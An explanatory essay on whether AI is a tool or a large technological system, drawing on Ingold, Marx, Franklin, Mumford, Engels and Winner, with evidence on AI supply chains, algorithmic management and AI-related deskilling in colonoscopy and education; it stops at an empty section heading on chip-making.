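# Tools versus technologies: the distinction between local tools and large technological systems, and its application to AI

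## Tools, machines and technological systems: the words and the claim

Several anthropologists, historians and critics of technology distinguish tools from technologies. They define a tool as something that a person or small group can make, understand and put down, and a technology as a large system of equipment, organisations, workers and supplies. Critics say that these systems, unlike tools, gather momentum, concentrate control and leave people little choice about using them. The distinction predates today's AI but has returned in the dispute over whether AI is "just a tool". Michael Sacasas (2026), in *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, argues that AI is an environment, which nobody can pick up and put down.

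A hammer and a chatbot illustrate the contrast. A smith can forge the hammer's head and a carpenter can shape its handle. After that, the hammer needs only someone to swing it and a new handle every few years, and it works just as well if the smith goes out of business. A chatbot needs a trained AI model, a data centre full of chips to run it, electricity and cooling for the chips, a network connection to the user, and a company that pays for all this and decides who gets an account. If any one of these fails, the chatbot stops working.

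### Making and delivering an AI model

The model behind a chatbot is stored as a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. A computer uses these numbers in a fixed mathematical formula that takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. To write an answer, the computer runs the formula, picks a likely word or fragment, adds it to the text and runs the formula again.

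The parameters start as random numbers, and a process called training adjusts them. The developer gathers an enormous body of text from websites, books and computer code, and runs it through the formula piece by piece. At each point the computer looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the fragment that came next in the text, and scores the error as −log *p*. If the model gave that fragment a 1 per cent chance, the error is about 4.6; at 50 per cent it is about 0.7. The computer then works out which way to nudge each parameter to reduce the error slightly, nudges them all, and moves on. For a large model, this continues over trillions of fragments.

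The resulting model is good at continuing texts but unreliable at answering questions. Developers therefore train it further on example answers written by people, on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Other organisations can then train it further themselves. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) describes how they fine-tune a general-purpose "foundation" model with a smaller quantity of data from the field where they plan to use it.

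Few organisations build a foundation model from scratch. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) attributes this to cost. It explains that organisations in medicine and law hold confidential data that model developers want, but they generally lack the computing power and specialists to build a model.

The developers in turn depend on others. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used a language model to extract from more than 13,000 public documents who supplies, funds or works with whom. Chip designers and manufacturers such as NVIDIA and TSMC are far upstream. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out data centres that hold the chips. Scale AI, a data company, has prepared or labelled training data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The firms that build applications on the models are downstream, as are their customers.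 TSMC ranks first on a score of how far upstream an organisation is as a supplier, and the American military and federal agencies rank near the bottom.

The same map gives a rough measure of concentration. Cen and colleagues took each company's share of all the recorded ties between companies, squared the shares and added them up. One divided by that sum is the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same sum. This number is about 18 for chips and computing, out of 740 companies in that part of the map. It is about 28 out of 1,204 for models and about 38 out of 559 for data. These figures count reported relationships rather than sales, and the search started from 36 large model developers, so firms close to those developers are bound to feature prominently. Still, the figures suggest that the chatbot's supply chain is most concentrated in hardware.

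A finished model reaches its users in two main ways. With a hosted model, the file stays on computers that the supplier owns or rents. Users send text to the model over the internet, through a web page or an API (application programming interface, a channel through which one program sends requests to another), and receive the answer the same way. The supplier sets the price and the rules and can alter or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can run it, even offline.

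The size of the computer needed to run a model depends mainly on the model's number of parameters. At two bytes each, 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good home computer can supply. A trillion parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes, which requires a rack of specialised chips. Compression can shrink these figures to about a quarter, with some loss of quality. Many people avoid needing this hardware by using an open-weight model on a hosting company's machines, but they then depend on that company.

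*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that open models may lack long-term support, while restricted APIs lock customers into a platform. For the comparison with the hammer, it matters more that someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it without its developer. In that respect the model is rather like a hammer, but hardly anyone could have made it at home. The contrast between tools and technologies tends to conflate being able to use something independently with being able to make it independently.

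### Four definitions

A **tool** is an object that extends what a person can do and whose movement and purpose that person directs. It need not be manufactured. The anthropologist Tim Ingold (2000), in *The perception of the environment*, gives the example of a beach pebble that he uses as a paperweight.

A **machine** is a device whose construction fixes the movements that the worker's skill would otherwise guide. Ingold takes this test from Karl Marx. Under it, the source of power hardly matters. A power drill runs on electricity but counts as a tool, because a hand and an eye still guide the bit. A hand-cranked device can be a machine, although muscle supplies all the force.

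**Technique** is a particular person's skill, learned by practice. It does not require a tool. A dancer, for example, uses only her body.

A **technological system** consists of artefacts, organisations, people, laws and resources that depend on one another to work. Writers who contrast technologies with tools use "technology" in this sense.

One object can fit several of these descriptions. The power drill is a tool in the carpenter's hand and also a small part of the system that generates and distributes electricity. The chatbot is plainly part of a technological system. It is harder to say whether it is also a tool, because the user supplies the purpose but the chatbot's parameters largely determine the "movement", which here is the choice of each next word.

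### A recent word and a warning about it

Most of the things now called "technology" existed before the word had its present, all-embracing sense. The American cultural historian Leo Marx (2010) traces the change in *Technology*. When the word entered English in the seventeenth century, it meant a branch of learning, or a treatise, about the mechanical arts. The arts themselves were called the useful arts, machinery, inventions or improvements. Jacob Bigelow, who taught at Harvard, put "technology" in the title of his published lectures in 1829, but he hardly used it in the text and had dropped it from the title by 1840. The founders of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in 1861, had technical education in mind. Around 1900 a few writers, notably the economist Thorstein Veblen and the historian Charles Beard, adopted a German usage and began to apply the word to the mechanical arts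 as a whole. The word did not become popular until the 1930s.

Leo Marx thinks that the word caught on because people had no name for a new kind of thing. Early industry had produced devices that an observer could picture singly, such as the spinning jenny or the steam engine. The railway could not work that way. Besides the locomotive it required

- other equipment, from track and bridges to stations and signals;
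- a corporation with a great deal of capital;
- specialised knowledge, including railway engineering and telegraphy;
- a trained workforce that could keep trains running day and night;
- changes in public rules, such as standard track gauges and time zones.

The engine was the part that everyone saw, and it was a small part of the whole.

One drawback of a word for such a whole is that nobody can say where the whole ends. Leo Marx tries to work out what car technology includes. The assembly lines, engineers, shareholders, dealers and repair shops surely belong to it, and perhaps the roads, the rubber and glass industries and the mines do too. The oil industry grew largely out of the car and at one point probably exceeded it in size and wealth. AI's boundary is also unclear. The map by Cen and colleagues includes some 4,500 organisations even after they removed the ones that seldom appear.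 It also contains loops, in which a chain of supply or investment leads back to the company where it began, so no company in the loop is clearly upstream of another.

Leo Marx argues that because the word "technology" is so vague, people come to treat technology first as a thing and then as an actor. He writes, "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." His example is the stock statement that the cotton-picking machine transformed southern agriculture and set off the migration of black farm workers to northern cities. The statement presents the machine as the actor and leaves out the landowners who bought the machines and stopped hiring the workers.

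"AI concentrates power" has the same grammar as the statement about the cotton-picker. It explains something only if the speaker can say who gains power over whom, and how. Otherwise it just restates the outcome. For instance, a supplier may be able to raise its prices because its customers have rebuilt their work around its model and would lose months by leaving. This is a mechanism one can look for evidence of.

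The warning can be taken too far, because a thing without intentions can still constrain people. Track of one gauge, for example, shuts out trains built for another, whatever the railway's current owners would prefer. Sacasas agrees with Leo Marx that the word "technology" gets in the way of clear thinking, but disagrees with him about how much agency to attribute to material things. The warning still implies, at least, that anyone who says a system compels or resists should be able to name the contracts, machines, habits or people that do so.

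### Different places to draw the line

The sharpest version of the contrast comes from green anarchists, many of whom trace domination to civilisation. An anonymous primer from the American magazine *Green Anarchy* defines a simple tool as "a temporary usage of an element within our immediate surroundings" for a specific task. It describes technology as a complex system that involves division of labour, resource extraction, and exploitation for the benefit of those who run it.

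Taken strictly, this definition of a tool includes a stone that someone picks up to crack a nut but excludes most of what is in an ordinary toolbox, such as a carpenter's hammer that someone else made, perhaps far away, and that its owner keeps for decades. The definition of technology has a different fault, which is that it includes exploitation and so makes "technology exploits people" true by definition rather than a finding. A reader who wants to know whether AI systems exploit anyone has to remove exploitation from the definition and examine the systems.

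In his best-known book on the subject, *Tools for Conviviality*, the social critic Ivan Illich (1973) does not distinguish tools from technologies. He uses "tools" for all rationally designed devices, tangible or not, including drills, pots, brooms, cars, power stations, cornflake factories, school curricula, marriage laws and road networks. According to *Illich as Revolutionary*, published by Ill Will, he chose the word because translators had rendered both Martin Heidegger's *die Technik* and Jacques Ellul's *la technique* as "technology". He wanted to break up that single category and to bring intangible products such as "education" under the same heading. He distinguishes instead between tools that people can use freely for their own purposes, which he called convivial, and tools that impose purposes on them. The distinction does not depend on size, since he counted the telephone network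 as convivial. Late in life he thought this account inadequate and spoke of a passage from an age of tools to an age of systems, though Sacasas knows of no place where he developed the idea at length.

Ingold uses "technology" to mean general, explicit knowledge that is valid no matter who applies it, and "technique" to mean the skills of particular people. His claim that "there is no such thing as technology in pre-modern societies" is therefore compatible with their members having had tools and used them well.

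Many other anthropologists would find that restriction too narrow. In their encyclopaedia entry *Technology*, Hobbis and Ketterer (2025) report a preference for the widest possible sense of the word, which covers stone tools as well as satellites. On this view, a technical object always belongs to a system that includes the gestures used to work it and the surroundings it depends on, so tools and systems cannot be strictly opposed.

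Comparison is still possible, as one case that Hobbis and Ketterer cite shows. Panará hunters in southern Amazonia make their own bows, but they have to buy guns and ammunition, which ties them more closely to the people they call "the whites". A hunter carries and aims both weapons by hand, so both are tools by the definition given above. They differ in what the hunter must keep getting from someone else. On this view, the distinction is a matter of degree and of particular supplies, which makes it less dramatic than the green-anarchist version but much easier to check.

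### Six questions

These authors disagree about the words partly because they care about different effects. The *Green Anarchy* primer lists most of these effects in one paragraph: technology separates users from what they do, leads to forms of authority, requires ever more technology to maintain it, and advances by its own momentum. These effects don't necessarily occur together. A system might hide a great deal of labour and still be easy to shut down, or be controlled by a single company while its users remain entirely free to refuse it. The claim that technologies differ from tools therefore divides into six questions, which can have different answers for the same AI system.

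1. Who holds the skill? A carpenter's skill with a hammer stays with the carpenter. Ingold holds that machines push the skilled person to the edge of the work, and a model that drafts, codes or diagnoses might do so too, or might call for new skills in the person who directs it.

2. Does the system need a central authority? Some large systems may be unworkable unless somebody commands them. In others the command may reflect who owns them and could take another form. Open-weight models are a useful case, since no one commands the copies.

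3. Can anyone stop it? One person can put a hammer down. A system in which many people have sunk money, training and careers is another matter, and the answer may differ for a user, a company and a government.

4. Is use optional? This was Illich's concern. A person may dislike chatbots and still have to deal with one because an employer, a school or a public office has left no other route.

5. Does the user stand apart from the system? Sacasas's objection to the word "tool" belongs here. Someone might be perfectly free to refuse AI, choose to use it, and find that the use has altered what they notice and how they judge.

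6. Whose labour goes unseen? Behind the chatbot's answer stand miners, chip-factory workers and the people who label data. Even a careful map can miss them: Cen and colleagues chart organisations, so Scale AI appears on theirs and the individual annotators do not.

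## Who holds the skill and sets the order of work

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Karl Marx compared two ways employers had organised production. He called the older one manufacture, meaning work by hand in a large workshop. From about the mid-sixteenth century to the end of the eighteenth, employers gathered specialised artisans under one roof and had each repeat a single operation. In the factories that followed, machines took over these operations.

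The artisan's job in such a workshop was narrow but skilled. He held the tool, watched its effect on the material and corrected its path, so he had to know what shape he was aiming at. In the factory, the machine's construction fixes the path of the cutting or spinning part, and therefore the form of the product. The operative keeps the machine supplied, which he could do without ever having seen the finished product.

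Skill gave the artisans some bargaining power. In *The Economic Doctrines of Karl Marx*, the Marxist theorist Karl Kautsky points out that an employer could not replace a skilled worker overnight or run the business without him. The workers knew this and tried to keep the work as close to handicraft as they could.

Marx wrote that a worker in manufacture uses a tool whereas a factory worker serves a machine, but on the same page he also wrote that in all capitalist production the instruments use the worker. Ingold reconciles these seemingly conflicting remarks by separating knowledge from will. The workshop artisan worked from his own knowledge but for someone else's purposes, since the employer chose what to make and could take away his living. The factory worker lost the use of his knowledge as well.

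Ingold connects this loss with the crank, which converts the back-and-forth motion of a limb into rotation. A violinist feels the string resist the bow, while a hurdy-gurdy player, who cranks a wheel that rubs against the strings, feels only the handle. One job can combine both kinds of action. A potter who drives the wheel with a foot is powering a machine while shaping the clay with skilled hands, and a motor could replace the foot without reducing the skill needed to shape the clay. Whether automation removes skill therefore depends on which part of the job it replaces. It can also create skilled work elsewhere. Marx noted that factories needed mechanics and engineers, who had higher pay and status than the operatives.

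### Skill that leaves the person

Ingold builds a wider theory of technical change on this contrast, starting from technique, which he regards as a form of knowledge in its own right. A woodcarver learns how a piece of wood behaves by cutting it, and needs no separate rules to direct the knife. He uses "technology" to mean explicit knowledge, which people can teach away from the workplace and engineers can build into a device. The person using the device then only has to carry out the operation.

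For Ingold, the important change in technical history is that guidance has moved out of people and into devices, which he calls externalisation. He does not see this history as a progression from simple to complex equipment, because a spear looks simple beside a power loom only if one leaves out the hunter, whose ability to track and throw is part of what makes the spear work.

The French archaeologist André Leroi-Gourhan had already described such a movement in five stages. People began with their bare hands, then held tools, then worked tools through levers and cranks, then harnessed animals or water, and finally built automatic machines that need only the push of a button. But Leroi-Gourhan thought the operation stayed much the same, because a body doing routine work with a tool already functions like a machine. Marx and Ingold disagree, because the kind of machine they describe does not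 respond to the material. *Convivial Fabrication* (Batra, Zunder and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 23 woodworkers, fibre artists and metalworkers, gives the current example of a laser cutter, which follows a line drawn in illustration software even where knotty wood is hard for the beam to burn through.

AI models fit this account only in part. A language model does take over guidance that a writer or programmer would otherwise supply, but its output varies with the wording of the request, while Marx's machine follows a fixed course whatever is in front of it. The knowledge in a model is also implicit. A model can draft a letter because training fitted its parameters to text by many people who had used that skill, not because anyone wrote down rules for it, and developers still cannot read most of what the parameters encode. Skill can therefore move from people to AI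 without anyone first stating its principles, a possibility that Ingold's scheme leaves out.

The same scheme explains his claim that pre-modern societies have tools and skills but no technology. He argues that among hunters and gatherers, working relationships are also kinship relationships, and a person's skills are part of who that person is. Production is not a separate sphere with its own principles. He models this on the argument in economic anthropology that "the economy" became a separate institution only with Western capitalism.

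In ancient China, planners seem to have laid down the work in advance and others carried it out, which would be a difficulty for Ingold's claim because the society was pre-modern.

### Simple tools and prescribed work

In *The Real World of Technology* (1990), Ursula Franklin sorts work by who decides how it is done. In what she calls holistic technology, workers control the making of a thing from beginning to end and make decisions along the way. They may specialise, but by product. One potter might make everyday pots and another pots for religious rites. Prescriptive technology divides work by process. Someone splits the job into steps and specifies each one precisely enough to fit the next, and each worker needs to know only one step.

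Her main example is the casting of large ritual vessels under the Shang dynasty, around 1200 BC. The work went roughly as follows:

1. A model-maker built a full-size model of the vessel, usually in clay, with all its decoration.
2. Potters covered the model with fine clay and then coarser clay, let the coating dry, cut it into segments and took these off like the peel of an orange.
3. They fired the segments, which had to withstand molten bronze, and put them back together around a core. This left a gap for the metal, with openings for pouring it in and letting the air out.
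4. Metalworkers mixed copper, tin and lead, melted the alloy in crucibles and poured it into the gap.

By the end of the dynasty some of these cauldrons weighed 800 kilograms or more. X-rays indicate that the founders cast each one in essentially a single pour. They therefore needed about a tonne of metal at over 1,000 °C, ready in many crucibles at nearly the same time.

A potter in this foundry worked with clay, a blade and a kiln. Her hands guided the work, so by Marx's test she was using tools. But she had little room for judgement, because other people had already decided what counted as a correct segment. Prescription doesn't require a machine, or even an unusual tool. The foundry looks much like what Marx called manufacture, but predates it by some 2,700 years.

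Franklin calls prescriptive technologies "designs for compliance", because people who work within them come to see outside control as normal. She also argues that the early spread of such work helped form Chinese bureaucracy and political thought. This argument is much more speculative than her account of the casting. She infers the division of labour from the objects and from a metallurgist's knowledge of what it would take to make them. That is reasonable evidence about the sequence of work but weak evidence about what the workers came to believe. Roman potteries and British factories divided labour in a similar way, under quite different governments.

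The bronze casters also count against Ingold's claim, though they don't refute it. Shang foundries separated specifying the work from carrying it out long before modern machinery. Ingold could answer that the model-maker's knowledge was itself craft knowledge, gained by practice, and did not draw on general science. In that case the foundries had prescription without technology in his sense, so externalising skill and prescribing work are two different changes.

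Franklin credits prescriptive methods with raising living standards, and her own example shows that they are ancient. She objects to their spread to tasks that need constant feedback and adjustment, such as teaching and caring for people. In *The Real World of Technology?*, a contributor to the Humanist email list criticized her for telling a story of a fall from a golden, holistic age, while acknowledging that this simplified her argument.

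She also distinguishes technology that makes work easier from technology that makes workers easier to control, and the same device can serve either purpose. A stand-alone word processor helps the typist, but once an office links its word processors into a system, managers can time the typists, split up their assignments and monitor how they interact. According to the historian David Noble, whom Batra and colleagues cite, computer-controlled machine tools were meant from the start to shift control from skilled machinists to management.

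### Software that manages workers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to allocate tasks, set the pace of work or assess performance. It is the closest modern counterpart to the Shang foundry, and the tools workers hold can be just as simple. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers, describes how they have to keep to a pace set by performance metrics while a handheld device records whether they do. It also reviews earlier research that found such monitoring especially effective with people who had no other job to go to, which suggests that the scanner's effect depends largely on how hard it is for workers to leave.

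In 2024 and 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) surveyed a representative sample of the working-age population across all EU member states. The survey covered digital devices, digital monitoring and algorithmic management, according to the JRC's *Data from the AIM-WORK survey* (2025). Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI* reports that 37 per cent of workers said their employer tracks their hours, and that algorithmic management affected about a quarter. Workers under the heaviest or most physical forms of digital control often reported more stress and less autonomy. The effects appeared milder for information work, particularly when done remotely.

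These are associations at one point in time. Employers may introduce such software mainly in jobs that already allow little discretion, in which case the software would explain less of the difference than it seems to. Much of the software is also not AI in any strict sense, since recording hours, for example, requires only a time clock.

Surveys of employers produce far higher figures. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, cites an employer survey that found adoption of 90 per cent in the United States and 79 per cent across European countries. These figures are higher partly because a firm counts as an adopter if it uses such software at all, even if the software affects only some of its staff.

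Control is tighter for people who find work through online platforms. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* reports that 43 per cent of the platform workers it surveyed were under "comprehensive control", which combines close surveillance with game-like incentives, penalties tied to performance, and tasks assigned by the software or the client. These workers might be translators or designers, who can keep their skill and still have no say over which task comes next.

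Managers have some choice in how they use the software. The AIM-WORK survey researchers write in Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* that the software can streamline work and often lowers physical risks, even as it raises psychological ones. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* also mentions Kusk and Bossen's research on a milder form, which they call "lenient algorithmic management".

### What happens to skill

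The best-known evidence that people can lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy. The doctor steers a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The software takes over only part of the looking, and the doctor still handles the instrument.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the software was introduced and in 145 of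 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

The drop has other possible explanations, most of which Budzyń and colleagues raise themselves. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the study had no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. The drop was also largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, and high rates tend to fall back by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this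 study.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, reported a prospective trial from Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

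| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the software. Once it was gone, neither group differed detectably from where it had started.

The Norwegian result is substantial evidence against the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were between 0.76 and 1.12 times the original odds. That range allows for a modest loss, but not one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. But the two studies counted different growths, and some of the inexperienced Norwegians did very few examinations in the last phase. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, so they may have come to rely on its marks and paid less attention when these were missing, without losing any underlying ability.

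The evidence of harm is stronger for people who have yet to learn a skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students who could use GPT-4 freely did 48 per cent better in practice sessions than those without it, but 17 per cent worse in an unaided exam. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a version of the model designed to tutor students largely avoided this harm.

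Liu and colleagues got a similar result with simpler tasks. In the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fractions, and those with AI could get a solution by typing "answer?". They later did worse than the control group on problems everyone had to solve unaided, and gave up more readily. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares trials of this kind, puts the effect across all of Liu's experiments, with 1,222 participants, at about −0.42 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this would place the average AI user at about the 34th percentile of the control group. The harm was mostly among participants who asked for solutions rather than hints.

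AI has also raised skill. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a randomised trial by Contractor and Reyes, gave some students an AI assistant for a single learning session and barred others from using one. All of them learned a lot, but the students with AI learned about a quarter more. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, the trial had 211 participants, the gain on a test without AI was 0.27 standard deviations, and most of it remained a week later. Most of the gain came from students who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

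Students with access to AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which could have inflated their scores. They also chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated to begin with. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) came closer to isolating the cause by varying the cost of asking for help with logic puzzles, though participants still decided whether to ask. When help cost less, people asked more often. Those who asked did worse afterwards, while people who did more of the reasoning themselves gained more skill.

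Together, these trials fit Ingold's idea that people acquire skill by using it. They do not show that AI must prevent this, since an explanation can leave most of the work to the student. The trials also cover short periods, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* rightly cautions that such results do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

A trial in Taiwan suggests that students can gain skill without controlling the order of their work. The educator Josh Brake, in *The Conviction That In The End Nothing Matters Except People*, describes how high-school students there learned to program in Python while an AI system estimated what each had mastered and chose the next exercise accordingly. Performance rose by 0.15 standard deviations. The Turkish students with unrestricted GPT-4 could ask for whatever they liked, but learned less. Franklin regarded education as the clearest case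 of a process that nobody should break into predetermined steps, but here a prescribed sequence seems to have helped. The Taiwanese students probably gave up little control, since a teacher or textbook normally sets the exercises. They also still had to solve every problem themselves.

### Directing a model in ordinary language

A language model can free someone from prescriptive work. Such work usually divides a job among people with different training, and the person who coordinates them controls the order of the steps. Someone with a capable model can design a small program, have the code written, test it and then change the design, in one afternoon and in any order. This looks like Franklin's specialisation by product, in which one person is responsible for the whole product.

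Whether the user controls the order of work depends on what they ask for. An independent craftsperson has three kinds of control at once, and it helps to consider them separately.

| Person | Chooses the purpose | Sets the order of steps | Guides the work itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent potter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Potter in a Shang foundry | No | No | Yes |
| Factory machine operative | No | No | No |
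| User who asks a model for a finished program | Yes | Hardly | No |
| User who directs a model step by step | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Employee who uses a model inside a fixed company procedure | No | No | In part |

A user who asks for a finished program is more like the employer in Marx's workshop than like an artisan. The employer decided what to make and relied on skills that he might not have had himself. People who could never have hired a programmer now have this power. But the model works out the steps, and the user may see only the result. An AI agent, which carries out a long series of actions without waiting for instructions, may take hundreds of steps that the user never looks at.

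A user can regain control of the order of work by asking for a plan, changing it and checking each stage. To do this, the user has to know what the stages are and what can go wrong in them. An experienced programmer knows this from years of doing the work. A beginner may not, and the trials with learners suggest that asking for solutions is a poor way to learn it. Using ordinary language helps people give instructions much more than it helps them judge the results, so people who already have the skill probably gain the most control, at least at first. This is an inference, because the trials measured what people could do afterwards, not who decided the order of the work.

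At work, the employer also influences how AI is used, and Franklin's example of the word processor applies almost unchanged. Two firms could use the same model in different ways. One might give its staff a chatbot and let each of them decide when and how to use it. The other might log every request, break the work into standard prompts and set an hourly quota.

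## Whether large systems need central authority

An employer who logs every request to a chatbot does so by choice, since the model would run just as well without the log. Some critics think that large systems leave much less choice, and that anyone who wants railways or nuclear power must also accept a chain of command. If this is true of AI, AI will concentrate power in a few hands whatever its owners intend. Otherwise, the concentration comes from decisions about ownership, price and law, which people could make differently.

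### Mumford's two kinds of technics

The American critic Lewis Mumford made the broadest version of the claim in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964). He used "technics" to mean tools and machines together with the ways people organise to use them. He thought two kinds had existed side by side since late Neolithic times. Democratic technics is small-scale production that relies mainly on human skill and animal energy. It can include machines, as long as the craftsman or farmer directs them. Authoritarian technics began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings brought scattered activities under one command. Mumford considered it immensely powerful but unstable, and the democratic kind weak but durable.

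The first authoritarian machines consisted of people. Kings organised labourers, soldiers and officials into bodies with specialised, replaceable parts, which could build a pyramid or destroy a city. These bodies broke down easily, since a single break in the chain of command could stop them. They also had little control over villages, and even Rome left conquered peoples much local autonomy once it had collected its taxes. Mumford believed that automation had removed the main weakness by replacing people who might disobey.

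Mumford later called such an arrangement a megamachine. As Loeb explains in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, the term covers political, economic, military and bureaucratic parts that all work towards one goal. In 1970 Mumford gave the computer a central place in the modern megamachine. He expected the computer to let those in power see everything their subjects did and punish any disobedience.

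Ancient rulers used force to make people submit, and Mumford asked why modern people submit without it. He answered that the modern system shares its products widely, from food and housing to medical care and education. In return, people must ask for nothing the system does not provide and accept whatever it does provide, in the quantities it requires. He called this a "magnificent bribe", though he granted that the goods were real.

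The bribe may explain why people tolerate central authority, but it doesn't show whether the system needs it. Mumford's history doesn't show this either, because the fact that kings organised the building of pyramids is little evidence that only kings could have. Mumford traced the danger to a human compulsion to control rather than to any particular invention. He also thought that people could keep the real benefits of modern technology if they cut the system back far enough to leave room for alternatives. On this view, people choose central authority, though often without noticing that they are doing so.

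### Engels's cotton mill

Karl Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels had made a narrower and more careful argument almost a century earlier in *On Authority*, which he wrote in 1872 against socialists who rejected authority in principle. He defined authority as the imposition of another's will on ours, and argued that large-scale industry would need it even after workers had taken over the factories.

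Engels's first example of the need for authority was a cotton mill, where the fibre passes through at least six operations, mostly in different rooms, before it becomes thread. All the machines run on one steam engine, so everyone has to start and stop at the same hours. Other questions, such as how to distribute materials, come up all the time. A delegate or a vote of the workers might settle them, but either way the individual has to comply with the result. Engels thought that a railway also needs a dominant will, which could belong to one person or to a committee. His third example was a ship in danger on the high seas, where everyone's life depends on instant obedience to one person.

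Engels was right that changing the owner does not free a mill worker from the timetable. But he counted a majority vote as authority, so his conclusion is weaker than it sounds. A steam-powered mill needs its workers to keep common hours, but either an owner or a vote could decide what those hours are. Of his examples, only the ship needs a single commander, and only while danger leaves no time for discussion.

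Coordination can also come from shared standards. Tens of thousands of separately owned networks make up the internet, and they exchange traffic because they follow the same technical rules. A network that ignores the rules cuts itself off, which is a kind of compulsion, but nobody directs the daily work of the whole. (A few functions, such as the top-level list of domain names, do have a central administrator.)

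The anarchist essay *"On Authority" 150 Years Later* objects that socialism is supposed to free workers from domination by the machine, so a socialist can hardly call industry despotic by nature. This objection makes Engels's conclusion awkward for his own side but doesn't show that it was false. Engels offered his opponents a compromise that would confine authority to what the conditions of production make inevitable, but it is difficult to work out how much authority that is.

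### Winner's test

The American political theorist Langdon Winner took up this difficulty in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), beginning with cases in which somebody uses a device to settle a dispute. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick's reaper factory in Chicago installed pneumatic moulding machines at a cost of about $500,000. Winner, drawing on the historian Robert Ozanne, reported that the machines made worse castings at a higher cost than the skilled moulders had. But unskilled workers could run them in place of the moulders, who had organised the local union. The company gave up the machines after about three years, once it had destroyed the union. The machines increased the owner's authority but did not need that authority to work.

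Winner then considered technologies that might be political by nature, and separated two claims that people often confuse. The stronger claim is that a system requires a particular kind of authority. The weaker is that it is compatible with one kind, perhaps strongly so, but would also work under another. His example of the stronger claim was the atom bomb, because as long as such weapons exist, their destructive power requires a closed and rigid chain of command, even in a democracy. Advocates of solar power usually made the weaker claim. They thought it suited a decentralised society because people could build and run the equipment locally, but a large corporation could also own solar farms.

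Winner also asked whether authority inside a technical system affects politics outside it. A ship may need a captain without the country needing a dictator, and supporters of nuclear power might likewise accept strict discipline inside a plant but deny that it affects political life outside. Winner doubted that the authority would always stay inside the system. A society that relied on plutonium, for example, might start to watch its citizens more closely to prevent theft. He also observed that managers tend to present smooth running as a necessity, and that this displaces other moral and political reasons.

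In *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) argue that philosophers who followed Winner have looked too narrowly at single artefacts and their immediate effects. This criticism matters for AI because the plant that made the chips needs someone in charge, while a parameter file on a disk does not. Whether central authority is needed should therefore be asked separately for each stage of the system.

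### Kaczynski's division

A similar division appears in *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995) by Theodore Kaczynski, an American murderer whose bombs killed three people and injured 23. Newspapers published the text after he threatened to go on killing. He distinguished small-scale technology, which a small community can use without outside help, from technology that depends on large-scale organisation, such as the refrigerator. A few local craftsmen could hardly build a refrigerator without factory-made parts, and it would be useless to them without reliable electricity. He inferred that organisation-dependent technology disappears, as Roman aqueducts did, when the organisation behind it collapses, while small-scale technology survives. However, people have lost some simple technologies as well.

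The division is reasonable, and anyone can apply it to a given technology by asking what a community would have to obtain from elsewhere. But it does not support Kaczynski's conclusion that industrial society leaves no room for freedom and that people should bring it down, because people can depend on an organisation without having to obey it. The firms that make compressors, generate power and sell refrigerators coordinate mostly through contracts and standards, and none of them commands the others or decides what the owner keeps in the refrigerator. Dependence gives a firm power over the owner when the owner has no alternative, which varies from one product to the next. Bringing down industrial society would also destroy the food and medical supplies that billions of people rely on.

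A chatbot belongs in the organisation-dependent class. Applying Winner's test also requires identifying which of the organisations behind it has to give orders, and to whom.

### Making the chips

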